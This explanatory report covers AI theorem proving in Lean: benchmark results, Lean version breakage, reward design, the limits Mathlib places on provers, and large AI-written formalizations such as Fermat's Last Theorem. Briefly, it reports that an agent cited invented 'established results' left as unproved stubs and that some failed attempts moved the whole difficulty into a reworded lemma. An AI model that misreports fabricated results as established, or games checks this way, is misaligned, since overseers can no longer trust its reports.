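One of AlphaProof's published proofs shows which steps come from the model and which from these tactics. The problem, from the 2018 Putnam competition, concerns a smooth function f from the plane to itself whose four partial derivatives p, q, r and s are positive everywhere, as is ps − (q + r)²/4. The task is to prove that f never sends two different points to the same point.

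Suppose that it did. Let u and w be the differences between the two points' coordinates. AlphaProof followed the line from one point to the other and considered u times the first coordinate of f plus w times the second. This quantity has the same value at both ends. But its derivative along the line is

D = pu² + (q + r)uw + sw²

If D is always positive, the quantity keeps increasing and cannot return to its starting value. Mathlib supplies the lemma that a function with a positive derivative is increasing, `strictMono_of_deriv_pos`, and the chain rule that gives the formula for D. It remains to show that D is positive. When u is 0, this follows from s being positive. Otherwise AlphaProof called `nlinarith` with two hints. One contained the square of 2sw + (q + r)u, and the other stated that u² is positive. They are enough because

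4sD = (2sw + (q + r)u)² + (4ps − (q + r)²)u²

and the right-hand side is positive. The model had to find the square, and `nlinarith` did the algebra.

The proof also uses a fact that holds only because of how Mathlib defines derivatives. Where a function has no derivative, Mathlib sets the derivative to 0. A nonzero derivative therefore shows that the function is differentiable at that point, and AlphaProof cites this lemma. In a textbook the argument would be circular, since one can't discuss the derivative's value before knowing that it exists.

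A short tactic call can trigger a lot of computation. In *Lean Refactor*, Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026) used AI to shorten Lean proofs and found that a proof's length was a poor guide to its checking time. When their system optimized only for length, checking time for miniF2F problems doubled on average, mainly because a few proofs became much slower. In those proofs, a powerful tactic had presumably replaced several simple steps.

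### Version lock

In November 2025, Timothy Chow copied the Putnam proof from AlphaProof's paper into Lean and got an error at `field_simp`. Alex Meiburg explained that the tactic had changed substantially and suggested a replacement. Wieser, who works on AlphaProof, said where to find the Lean version the proof needed. The mathematics was still correct, but the proof worked only with the older release.

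This is version lock, in which a prover learns the names and conventions of one release of Lean and Mathlib and later releases change them. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes changes to Lean's syntax, changes to the names or structure of Mathlib's definitions, and changes in what a tactic does. Chow's error was of the third kind. *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3-mini, when asked for a Lean 4 proof of the formula for 1 + 2 + … + n, opened it with `begin`, which is Lean 3 syntax.

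Lu and colleagues measured the effect by running 194 long miniF2F proofs that worked in Lean 4.19.0, unchanged, on later releases. They also tested their system's shortened versions of these proofs.

| Lean release | Original proofs that still work | Shortened proofs that still work |
|---|---|---|
| 4.20.1 | 194 | 194 |
| 4.22.0 | 187 | 189 |
| 4.26.0 | 141 | 168 |
| 4.29.0 | 140 | 166 |

Over ten releases, 28% of the original proofs broke, most of them between versions 4.22.0 and 4.26.0. Shortened proofs broke less often here, perhaps because they have fewer places to break. On PutnamBench, however, the original proofs broke less often than the shortened ones.

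The loss for a working prover should be smaller than 28%, since it can attempt a theorem several times. If two proofs of the same theorem each had an independent 28% chance of breaking, both would break about 8% of the time. In practice, a model's proofs tend to use the same tactics, so they often break together.

Developers can avoid the problem by staying on an old release, but then they keep its bugs and miss new lemmas. In June 2026, Pythagoras-Prover's developers still tested on a 4.9.0 release of Lean, in an environment like that of earlier work, which makes scores easier to compare. But Lean 4.9.0 has the reporting bug behind DeepSeek's false PutnamBench proofs, and DeepSeek had to leave out nine PutnamBench problems that did not work with that version.

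The other remedy is to let the prover look things up. Models often invent names that sound like Mathlib lemmas, which *MathAdv* (2026) identifies as one of four common reasons for failure. Some of the successful proofs it examines are short because the model found a library result that nearly matched the goal. *AIProver* (2026) presents an agent that translates research mathematics and is instructed to search the installed copy of Mathlib whenever it isn't sure of a name.

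*VERITAS* (2026) describes a prover that does this automatically. It indexes 176,873 theorems and lemmas from its copy of Mathlib. When Lean reports an unknown name, the system splits the name into words and shows the model the three closest real names. In a test on ten theorems, the model used one of the suggestions in 23 of 32 such cases. Such a prover doesn't need retraining each time Mathlib renames a lemma, because its developers can rebuild the index.

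### More than a yes or no

A pass-or-fail reward discards information such as an unknown-name error. Kim and Yun recovered some of this information by scoring each tactic during training. In a proof that passes, every tactic gets 1. In a proof that fails, each tactic before the first error gets −0.05, and the rest get −0.1. The program subtracts the group's average pass rate from these scores and adds the result to the usual advantage, but only at the first word of each tactic, which matters most because it determines the kind of step.

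Suppose two of eight attempts pass, so the average is 0.25. In a failed proof that breaks at the third tactic, the first two tactics get an extra −0.30 and the rest get −0.35, so even the correct steps count against the model, though slightly less. The difference matters more when all eight attempts fail, because the ordinary advantage is then 0 for every attempt, while the tactic rewards still favour the steps before the error over those after it.

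Kim and Yun compared this with training on the pass-or-fail reward alone. They used two small provers, STP-Lean and a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, with 64 attempts per problem:

| Prover and benchmark | Before training | Pass-or-fail reward | With tactic rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean, miniF2F | 56.7% | 57.9% | 59.2% |
| STP-Lean, ProofNet | 19.1% | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, miniF2F | 57.2% | 57.4% | 57.8% |
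| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, ProofNet | 17.7% | 17.6% | 18.5% |

The tactic rewards roughly doubled the gain in the first row. The other differences are small compared with the variation between runs, which was often around half a point. A 5-second limit on each check gave the worst results because too many valid proofs timed out, but 30 seconds was sometimes worse than 10 or 15. Kim and Yun think the shorter limits push the model towards concise proofs.

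Large general-purpose models can use Lean's messages without special training. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, built agents in which Gemini 3.1 Pro writes part of a proof, reads Lean's errors and tries again. Their most capable agent can also send an unfinished step to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a report of failure. A disproof shows that the step is false and the agent needs a new plan, whereas a failure might mean only that the step was hard.

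This agent solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators, for a few hundred dollars each. On one of them, AlphaProof proved every step except one. Gemini split that step into three smaller lemmas, and AlphaProof then proved the rest. DeepSeek's outlines divide the work in the same way, but Gemini could revise the outline after seeing what had failed.

Tsoukalas and colleagues then gave the nine solved problems to a basic agent that had only Gemini and Lean. It solved all nine, though at a higher cost on the harder ones. The researchers see this as part of a shift from specially trained provers to simple loops around stronger general models. They tested the basic agent only on problems that the full system had already solved, so the results can't show how the two would compare on the other 344.

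When the full system failed, its best attempts often moved the whole difficulty into one lemma that was a slightly reworded version of the theorem. Others relied on lemmas that the agent left as `sorry` and described as established results from the literature. The researchers looked for these results and found that the agent had made them up.

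## Whether gaps in Mathlib limit provers more than the checker does

An agent fails when it cites a theorem that isn't in Mathlib, whether it invented the theorem or the theorem is real but nobody has added it. It is therefore plausible that gaps in the library limit provers more than any fault in the checker does, meaning that a given prover, with a fixed budget and list of problems, would solve more of them with a larger library than with a better checker.

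Gaps in Mathlib can limit a prover in three ways. If a definition is missing, nobody can state a problem that depends on it until someone writes that definition. If a lemma is missing, the prover can attempt a problem that needs it but has to prove the lemma too. And if a field has few proofs in Lean, the prover has had few examples to learn from.

The checker can make errors, it can take too long, and in training it usually returns only a pass or a fail. The errors that worry developers let false proofs through, so correcting them lowers a prover's score. When Vamshi and Yang audited DeepSeek's small model, for example, its best PutnamBench result fell from 44 problems to 25. A more accurate checker makes a score trustworthy but rarely raises it. The claim that gaps in Mathlib limit provers more than the checker does is therefore interesting only if a "better" checker can also be a faster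 or more informative one.

### What a missing lemma costs

Since a prover can state and prove a missing lemma itself, the gap never stops it in principle. The limit is one of cost.

Suppose a proof takes 20 steps if it can cite a certain lemma, and proving the lemma takes another 60. The prover gets each step right 95% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the attempt. The chances of success are:

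with the lemma in the library: 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

with the lemma's proof written inline: 0.95⁸⁰ ≈ 1.7%

The expected number of attempts is 1 divided by the chance of success. A prover can also prove the lemma separately, store it, and cite it. The table compares the three routes, and its last column shows the same calculation for a prover that gets 99% of steps right.

| Route | Expected attempts at 95% per step | Expected attempts at 99% per step |
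|---|---|---|
| Cite the lemma from the library | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Prove the lemma once, store it, then cite it | 24.5 | 3.1 |
| Prove everything inline | 60.5 | 2.2 |

At 95%, having the lemma in the library saves a great deal of work. If other theorems need the lemma, storing it soon saves more work than it takes. Ten such theorems would take about 50 attempts with the lemma stored and about 605 without it.

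If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the library saves far fewer steps. Working inline then takes fewer attempts than storing the lemma, but they are longer, so it takes about 179 steps in total, while storing the lemma takes 134. Error messages also reduce this saving. If Lean's messages let a prover repair a wrong step instead of starting again, then even at 95% the inline proof takes only about 84 tries at single steps, compared with 21 for the proof that cites the lemma. With such repairs, the number of tries grows in proportion to the length of the missing material, not exponentially.

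But missing material can be far longer than 60 steps. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the written proof was 18 pages long and a later Lean version was 1.2 million lines. The main reason for the difference was that the written proof could cite one deep result that the Lean version had to derive from first principles.

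Those 1.2 million lines are nearly half the size of Mathlib. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes an AI system that formalized two recent papers on other Erdős problems, and its longest development had 14,592 lines. Verbose code may account for some of this 80-fold difference, but it is unlikely to account for all of it. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, normally gives a model a budget of $300 for each Erdős problem. Spread over 1.2 million lines, that would be a fortieth of a cent per line.

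### What a better checker could add

A test on 492 open conjectures gives some idea of how much the choice of checker matters. Tsoukalas and colleagues took the conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) and used Gemini to translate them into Lean. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) then ran general-purpose models on the same statements. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the three models he ran on the full set, solved 147 with a limit of $50 per conjecture.

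SafeVerify had checked those solutions. Adamczewski rechecked Claude's submissions with comparator, and the score changed from 147 to 144. Comparator accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected for running out of resources, but it did not confirm the solutions to five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect. So the older checker's resource limits had lowered Claude's score by two, out of 492 conjectures.

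A faster checker might also allow more attempts. Adamczewski found that the share of conjectures solved rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending. If faster checking doubled the number of attempts for the same money, the share solved would rise by about three points on this trend. More informative rewards in training have had a similarly small effect so far. Kim and Yun's tactic-level rewards beat the pass-or-fail reward by at most 1.3 points.

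Lean's error messages matter far more while a model is writing a proof. Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, built an agent around Claude Opus 4.5 one part at a time and tested it on 100 PutnamBench problems. They started with independent attempts and then added these parts:

1. Lean's feedback on the previous attempt, so that the model could revise its proof
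2. A memory, in which the model kept notes on what it had learned from earlier attempts
3. Tools for searching Mathlib and the web

Feedback gave the largest gain, memory the next largest, and search the smallest.

This is weaker evidence against the claim than it looks. The messages come from the checking side and the search tool from the library side, but neither the checker nor Mathlib changed. The agent gained by using Lean's existing messages more fully, and the search tool changed how easily the model could find lemmas. Putnam problems are undergraduate mathematics, so Mathlib already contains most of what they need.

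Requena and colleagues found that the model's largest sources of error were misidentified or misused Mathlib theorems and tactics. Memory and search tools together cut naming errors by 53%. These errors occur when a lemma exists but the prover doesn't know its name or how to apply it, and a larger library could make them worse.

*REAL-Prover* (2025) points to a larger benefit from searching Mathlib, at least for an earlier kind of system. It presents a prover that looks up relevant Mathlib theorems at each step, along with FATE-M, a benchmark of undergraduate algebra that relies only on definitions and lemmas in Mathlib. According to Requena and colleagues, the prover improved on earlier tree-search provers by more than 10% on FATE-M. This compares whole systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of looking up theorems. Requena and colleagues' own agent later solved 98% of the benchmark.

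### The same exercises with unfamiliar definitions

The most direct evidence for the claim comes from changing the definitions in a problem while keeping the mathematics the same. Terence Tao's textbook *Analysis I* builds up numbers, limits and other basic concepts from scratch, as does his Lean version. *TaoBench* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes 150 exercises from it and rewrites each with Mathlib's definitions. Experienced Lean users checked the pairs and corrected 33 of the translations.

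The table shows how many of the 150 exercises each model solved. The specialised provers in the first four rows had 128 attempts at each exercise, and the general-purpose models had 8.

| Model | With Tao's definitions | With Mathlib's definitions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 7 billion parameters | 62 | 104 | 42 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 8 billion | 56 | 106 | 50 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32 billion | 74 | 109 | 35 |
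| Kimina-Prover, 8 billion | 33 | 75 | 42 |
| GPT-5.1 | 78 | 97 | 19 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69 | 91 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71 | 105 | 34 |

Across the specialised provers, including a version of DeepSeek's that did not write out its reasoning, success rates fell by an average of 26 percentage points. The drop was much larger for exercises that needed many new definitions. When an exercise needed none, these provers solved about 67% of Tao's versions and 68% of Mathlib's. When it needed ten or more, they solved 6% of Tao's and 53% of Mathlib's, although the kernel could check both versions equally well.

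One of the exercises is backwards induction. In Mathlib's terms it says:

```lean
theorem backwards_induction {n : ℕ} {P : ℕ → Prop}
    (hind : ∀ m, P (m + 1) → P m) (hn : P n) :
    ∀ m, m ≤ n → P m
```

If a property passes from each natural number to the one before it, and n has the property, then so does every number up to n. Goedel-Prover's larger version proved this in 64 of 128 attempts when the statement used Lean's own natural numbers. It failed all 128 attempts at Tao's version, which defines the natural numbers as a new type and m ≤ n as n = m + a for some number a. It could no longer rely on Mathlib's lemmas about order, or on tactics such as `omega`, which work on Lean's own numbers but not on the new type.

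Taylor and colleagues conclude that the models' main problem is generalizing poorly to new definitions. That probably explains part of the results, but the experiment also took away lemmas. Each exercise came with the material needed to state it, but not everything useful for proving it. A human who knew Tao's definitions perfectly would still have had to prove the missing facts about order. The results therefore reflect two of the library's limits, missing lemmas and a lack of familiar examples.

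The smaller losses of GPT-5.1 and Gemini suggest that familiarity matters, because those models had no special training in theorem proving and faced the same missing lemmas. With the definitions removed from the prompt, Goedel-Prover's larger version still solved 46 of the 150 exercises, compared with 74 with them. Many of the 46 needed no new definitions, or only ones close to Mathlib's.

Mathlib's version isn't always easier for a prover, because the generality that makes Mathlib reusable can also make proofs harder to find. The squeeze theorem says that a function trapped between two others with the same limit has that limit too. DeepSeek's prover succeeded on it twice in 128 attempts with Tao's definition of a limit and never with Mathlib's. Tao uses the textbook definition with ε and δ, while Mathlib uses filters, a more general and abstract way to describe limits.

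An earlier benchmark, *miniCTX* (Hu, Zhu and Welleck, 2024), tests models on theorems from Lean projects and textbooks. These theorems depend on definitions and lemmas absent from the models' training data. Models that could read the preceding code did substantially better than models that saw only the current goal. Developers can therefore help models handle unfamiliar material without adding any of it to Mathlib.

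Taylor and colleagues tested only models from 2025, and later ones may have closed much of the gap. Progress on another set of benchmarks has been very fast since then.

### Algebra at the edge of Mathlib

FATE-H and FATE-X are harder successors to FATE-M, with 100 algebra problems each. *FATE* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes FATE-H as graduate-level and FATE-X as at or above the level of a PhD qualifying exam. For 38 of the FATE-X problems, Mathlib lacked definitions that the statement needed, such as that of a Gorenstein ring, so people first had to write them, an average of 2.4 per problem.

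| Who or what attempted the problems | FATE-H | FATE-X |
|---|---|---|
| Best of eight models in November 2025, 64 attempts | 3% | 0% |
| Requena and colleagues' agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 66% | 24% |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, from ByteDance | 80% | 33% |
| Leanstral 1.5, from Mistral AI | 87% | 34% |
| PhD students and postdocs in algebra, writing ordinary proofs | 73% | 21% |

The last row comes from a small experiment in which each person had two and a half hours for five problems. The figures for Leanstral are from Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5*.

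Requena and colleagues reported 66% on FATE-H in February 2026, and Mathlib cannot have changed enough in the three months since the earlier scores to explain the improvement. The earlier models had to write each proof in one go. The new agent used a newer language model and could read Lean's errors, search Mathlib and revise up to 50 times. Taken alone, the November 2025 scores would have fitted the claim well, because provers did badly near the edge of Mathlib and failed completely beyond it.

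FATE-X scores are still much lower, and missing definitions explain only part of this. The other 62 FATE-X problems use only definitions from Mathlib. Leanstral solved 34 problems, so even if all of them were among those 62, it failed on at least 28 that needed no new definition. Missing lemmas may have caused some of those failures. The mathematics is also harder, as the human scores show.

Results in category theory, which studies mathematical structures through the maps between them, have changed just as rapidly. On LeanCat, a benchmark for that field, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 9% of the problems with 32 attempts at each, while Requena and colleagues' agent solved 59% in a single run.

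### Which open problems could be stated at all

Benchmark scores don't reflect definitions missing from Mathlib, because a problem that nobody can state in Lean never enters the benchmark. For example, the 353 Erdős statements that Tsoukalas and colleagues tried were those that volunteers and Google DeepMind staff had already written in Lean. The mathematician Thomas Bloom's online catalogue had over 1,200 Erdős problems, many of them already solved.

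The nine solved statements also amount to less than nine solved problems. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, count seven problems behind them, because some statements are parts or variants of the same problem:

| Erdős problem | What the agent settled |
|---|---|
| 26, 125, 152 and 846 | The problem, without ambiguity |
| 741 | The problem under some readings of the word "density", with one reading still open |
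| 12 | Two of three parts |
| 138 | Only a variant, which Erdős had also posed |

Gaps in Mathlib's definitions probably don't explain why most of the other Erdős problems were missing. For their benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 conjectures that Bloom considered especially interesting and difficult. Fifty already had a Lean statement. An AI pipeline wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. None of those 18 statements required anyone to build a new theory first, so they had been missing only because nobody had written them.

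The OEIS conjectures were selected more narrowly. Tsoukalas and colleagues started with 2,649, asked Gemini to choose 500 that were interesting, not famous, and good candidates for automated proving, and then dropped eight for technical reasons. The conjectures mostly use whole numbers and elementary operations, which Mathlib covers well. To check the translations, the agent first had to prove that each formal sequence started with the right numbers.

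These 845 statements are therefore a poor sample for testing the claim. All of them could be stated, so a missing definition cannot explain any of the failures. A similar collection from a field that Mathlib barely covers would look very different, though it might be impossible to assemble.

Tsoukalas and colleagues say their successes were concentrated in areas such as combinatorics, number theory and convex optimization, where Mathlib is mature and problems often split into manageable parts. This fits the claim that gaps in Mathlib limit provers, but most of the problems they tried came from those areas. They also tried four open problems in algebraic geometry and solved two, one of which had been open for about fifteen years. The proof of that problem rewrote it as a set of inequalities and worked through the cases, so it may have needed little geometry from Mathlib.

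The reworded lemmas and invented results in the agent's failed attempts do not support the claim, because neither involves a real theorem missing from Mathlib.

### Other reasons why provers fail

#### The language model

The OEIS conjectures give a rough measure of how much the model matters. Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro and AlphaProof, solved 44 of the 492. A few months later, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 147 with a much simpler agent at a similar cost per solution. Both teams used the same statements and accepted only proofs that passed SafeVerify, and Mathlib had grown only slightly. Much of the difference must come from the better model, although the agents also differed.

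In a cleaner comparison by Adamczewski and Bloom, five models attempted the same 68 conjectures with the same tools and a limit of $300 each. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none. One of its solutions settled Erdős problem 74, which concerns infinite graphs in which every piece with n points becomes two-colourable after removing a few edges, where "few" is a limit that grows slowly with n. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a graph could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly the limit grew. GPT-6 Astra proved that if the limit grows slowly enough, three colours always suffice.

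The argument is elementary, so the other models did not need a larger library to find it. GPT-6 Astra found a disproof in all six attempts at this problem, some with other budgets or set-ups.

Model strength may matter less when someone has already found the proof. *Numina Fuse* (2026) describes a system for formalizing known mathematics, used in a project on the Kakeya conjecture, and reports that inexpensive models could do the proof search with similar accuracy. In contrast, neither the smaller Gemini models that Tsoukalas and colleagues tried nor AlphaProof working alone solved any of the nine Erdős statements. A formalization project can break a known proof into small steps before the prover starts, which would explain the difference.

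#### Search and budget

More elaborate search has had limited benefits. Tsoukalas and colleagues' full system was two to five times cheaper than their basic agent on two of the solved Erdős statements, but about half as cost-efficient on the others they compared. On 100 of the OEIS conjectures, neither a more complex agent nor access to 476,000 mathematics papers improved the results. The papers are a useful comparison with Mathlib because they describe many theorems that it lacks, but a model that finds a proof in a paper still has to write it in Lean.

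Spending more does help. Claude Fable 5 solved 44 of those 100 conjectures with $200 for each. Adamczewski and Bloom's further attempts with GPT-6 Astra raised its total from two to five of the 68 Erdős problems. All attempts together cost over $220,000.

#### Hard problems with little background

Some problems require a new idea much more than background results. Many of Bloom's 68 conjectures can be stated in one sentence. One is that every triangle-free graph on 5n points can be made two-colourable by removing at most n² edges. When a prover fails on such a problem, a gap in Mathlib may be the reason, but it is often not the most likely one. The combinatorics problems that AlphaProof missed in 2024 were of this kind, although the snail problem was also awkward to express in Lean.

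#### Too little training material

Provers could also fail because they have practised on too few problems. This explanation overlaps with the claim that gaps in Mathlib limit them, since Mathlib supplies many of the available proofs. AlphaProof's 80 million statements show that developers can produce practice problems in bulk by translating them into Lean, but the translations are limited to the mathematics Mathlib covers.

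More training on formal proofs may also weaken a model's informal reasoning. Jiang and colleagues had experts mark the ordinary mathematical reasoning that models wrote before their Lean code. On FATE-H, the general-purpose DeepSeek-R1 reasoned correctly on 71% of the problems and the specialised DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on only 39%, although both came from the same base model. The specialised prover was worse at finding and repairing flaws in its own arguments, and Jiang and colleagues suspect that its training may be responsible.

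### Provers that need no library

A model that writes proofs in ordinary language can cite any published theorem and use any definition. Comparing such models with formal provers might show how much gaps in Mathlib limit formal provers, but formal provers also have to write correct Lean, which could account for some of the difference.

That second burden used to be large on FATE-H. DeepSeek-R1 produced no valid Lean proof in 64 attempts at each problem, despite its 71 correct arguments. Experts examined the Lean code that went with those arguments and found that 70 of the submissions misused Mathlib or cited things that weren't in it, and 70 had errors in the Lean language itself. FATE-H stays within Mathlib's coverage, so R1 mostly failed to use a library that already had the right definitions.

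At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, an experimental OpenAI model and Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think each solved five of the six problems in ordinary language, as *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) recounts. Both scored 35 points, seven more than AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored together in 2024. The problems were different and the models were newer, so gaps in Mathlib can't fully explain the lower score in 2024.

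Formal provers have since caught up on competition problems. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two systems that solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition in Lean. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover* (2026) reports that the company's system has solved all 672 problems in PutnamBench, at an average cost of about $74. Mistral AI reports 100% on miniF2F.

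Models still have a wider choice of research problems in ordinary language than in Lean. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) mentions a project in which an AI system screened 700 open Erdős conjectures in ordinary language and experts evaluated the results. That is about twice as many problems as Tsoukalas and colleagues had available in Lean. The two sets cover similar subject matter, so the difference again reflects which problems people had stated in Lean more than what Mathlib could express.

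The drawback of this freedom is that people have to check the proofs. In the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, 7 of the 10 problems received at least one passing grade. Thirty expert referees reviewed the 39 submissions, with two or three on each. A reward for reinforcement learning can't depend on that much expert time.

Some developers combine the two approaches. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro wrote proofs of several Erdős problems in ordinary language, and Harmonic's Aristotle translated them into Lean. This separates the search for an idea from the work of filling gaps in the library, but the gaps still have to be filled, as the 1.2 million lines for the unit distance result show.

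### Where the claim holds

A direct test would run the same prover twice on the same problems, with the same budget, and add a missing part of the library before the second run. None of these experiments does that. Taylor and colleagues come closest, but they replaced basic concepts that a prover uses constantly. Adding a specialised theory to Mathlib would help with far fewer problems. With that caution, the evidence supports different answers for different systems:

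| Provers and period | Kind of problem | Does the library limit them more than the checker? |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised provers of 2025 | Textbook exercises with unfamiliar definitions | Yes, by a wide margin |
| Specialised provers of 2025 | Algebra that Mathlib covers | Yes, but mainly because they used the library badly |
| Agents of 2026 | Competition problems | No, since the best ones now solve nearly all of them |
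| General-purpose models of 2026 | Erdős and OEIS statements | Perhaps, but the model and the budget matter more than either |
| The strongest systems of 2026 | Research that depends on large theories missing from Mathlib | Yes, because of the cost |

The claim is partly true, because improving current checkers would help provers little. The checkers rarely reject valid proofs, and Lean already produces the error messages that have helped agents most. Even a modest benefit from a larger library could exceed the remaining benefit from a better checker.

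A gap in Mathlib also doesn't put a problem out of reach for a developer with enough money. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that by 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of Bloom's 68 conjectures, all of which had been open in August. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release, and Epoch AI links to Lean proofs from it. OpenAI's budget was not limited to $300 per problem.

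## Libraries written by AI provers

Fermat's Last Theorem is the largest well-documented test so far of how big a gap in Mathlib AI systems can fill and whether others can use the result. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathlib already contained the statement but lacked much of the theory behind the proof. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had written about 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days the previous month to prove it.

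### What the Fermat proof needed

Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Anthropic's model, Claude, followed a simplified version by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor. In outline:

1. Suppose aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for a prime p. These numbers define an elliptic curve with very unusual properties, called the Frey curve.
2. A theorem of Barry Mazur shows that a set of symmetries attached to the curve does not split into simpler parts.
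3. Wiles's argument shows that the curve is modular, meaning that it corresponds to a modular form, a function with a great many symmetries.
4. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet then produces a modular form of weight 2 and level 2. No form of the required kind exists, so the numbers a, b and c can't exist either.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a day-by-day account of the run, lists what Claude had to build because Mathlib did not have it, including modular curves and their Jacobians, Hecke algebras, Néron models and Tate curves. Claude proved the deep theorems only in the special cases the argument needed.

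### How the agents divided the work

Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher who also leads a group at Columbia University, started the project as a test. Claude's first attempts failed. The agents had some early success, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Code from these attempts makes up about 7% of the final proof, not counting boilerplate.

The work succeeded after the team moved it to Prove2Me, an open platform for formalizing mathematics. According to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia lab that hosts the platform, Peng and Shuze Chen built it with Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prove2Me* that the platform stores each theorem's statement separately from its proofs, and that nobody can edit the statement. An agent may prove a theorem by citing other statements on the platform, including ones that nobody has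 proved yet. Each unproved statement then becomes a separate task. When an agent proves the last of them, the platform marks the original theorem as proved.

For the even-numbers theorem, one agent could cite the statement 2·w1 + 2·w2 = 2·(w1 + w2) and leave its proof to another agent. DeepSeek's outlines divide a proof in the same way, but within one file. On Prove2Me, dozens of agents could work in parallel, each compiling only the statements it needed. The shared graph of statements showed agents what to do next, which helped when their memory of the project degraded. Every statement had a plain-language description, so agents could search for results to reuse.

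The run began on 7 August. Claude had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth. The agents often overestimated the remaining work. On the fifth morning, they planned one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's part but finished it that evening. At 10 p.m. on 17 August, an agent proved the last open statement, and within seconds the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved.

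Before anyone worked on a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true, and this caught several false ones. On the final day, one reviewing agent approved a false lemma because it had argued a case that it should have computed. Another agent then found a counterexample. The kernel would never have accepted a proof of that lemma, so the review saved time but wasn't needed to keep the result correct.

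The final proof uses 29,511 theorems, plus about 533,000 smaller lemmas inside their proof files. Claude produced about six billion output tokens, or roughly 200,000 per theorem.

### What people had already supplied

During the run, people wrote no Lean except the one-line statement of the goal. They also commented on priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish Mazur's theorem soon. But Claude started with Mathlib, the published proof, and two Lean projects on Fermat's Last Theorem, all written by people. One is Buzzard's project at Imperial College London, whose plan Claude followed for the opening reduction. The other, flt-regular, proves the theorem for a class of exponents called regular primes.

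Claude adapted 106 files from these projects, out of 60,474 in total. The projects are more important than that small share suggests. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard explains that Anthropic's main argument works only for prime exponents of at least 17. The flt-regular theorem covers the smaller cases, since the smallest irregular prime is 37.

Buzzard also writes that the formalization adds essentially nothing to mathematical knowledge, because it faithfully follows the early literature and he was already 99.9% sure of the proof. He is interested instead in AI's new ability to formalize thousands of pages of research from start to finish.

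### How Anthropic checked the whole proof

Prove2Me had checked each proof separately, using `sorry` in place of the proofs of the statements it cited, so two theorems that cited each other could both pass without either having a real proof. Anthropic's team therefore recompiled all 29,511 proofs outside the platform, and a day later built everything as a single Lean project. Lean does not allow files to import one another in a circle, so the single build ruled out circular proofs.

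The build also fails if the final theorem uses `sorry` or any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones. Comparator then confirmed the statement and replayed the whole proof through the official kernel. Nanoda also accepted every declaration, after Anthropic applied small patches that made it faster without changing its rules. Buzzard separately compiled the code and ran comparator.

### Sphere packing, textbooks and finite groups

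In March 2026, the company Math Inc. announced an AI-written formalization of Maryna Viazovska and her collaborators' solution to the sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions. The problem asks how densely equal spheres can fill space. According to Hales, the system wrote about 500,000 lines, later pruned to about 200,000. By comparison, people spent about 20 work-years on the formal proof of the three-dimensional problem.

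The pruning shows that line count is a poor measure of how much mathematics a project contains. If Anthropic could shorten the Fermat proof by the same 60%, its 10.5 million non-boilerplate lines would fall to 4.2 million, which is still more than Mathlib. Math Inc. had announced the eight-dimensional case only about a week earlier, so the second project may have reused parts of the first, though Hales doesn't say so.

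Meta translated 26 textbooks in a project called ATLAS. Textbooks usually state results in a general form, so these translations should be easier to reuse than the special cases in the Fermat proof. But some of the theorem statements were translated incorrectly, so those theorems are not useful.

Tau Ceti is a library in which AI writes all the mathematics. It began as an experiment by the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative with academic and industry partners. People decide what it should cover by writing detailed plans called roadmaps. AI agents write the code, and other AI agents review it against rules written by people. The rules require reviewers to look for wrong translations, statements that hold for trivial reasons, and proofs that only move the difficulty elsewhere. Tau Ceti depends on the latest version of Mathlib and follows its design decisions.

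Axiom used definitions from Tau Ceti to state the classification of finite simple groups. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of Lean. Their work needed far more repairs than Claude's work on Fermat's theorem, because the team had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published literature. The most substantial departure concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, describes an alternative route to that theorem.

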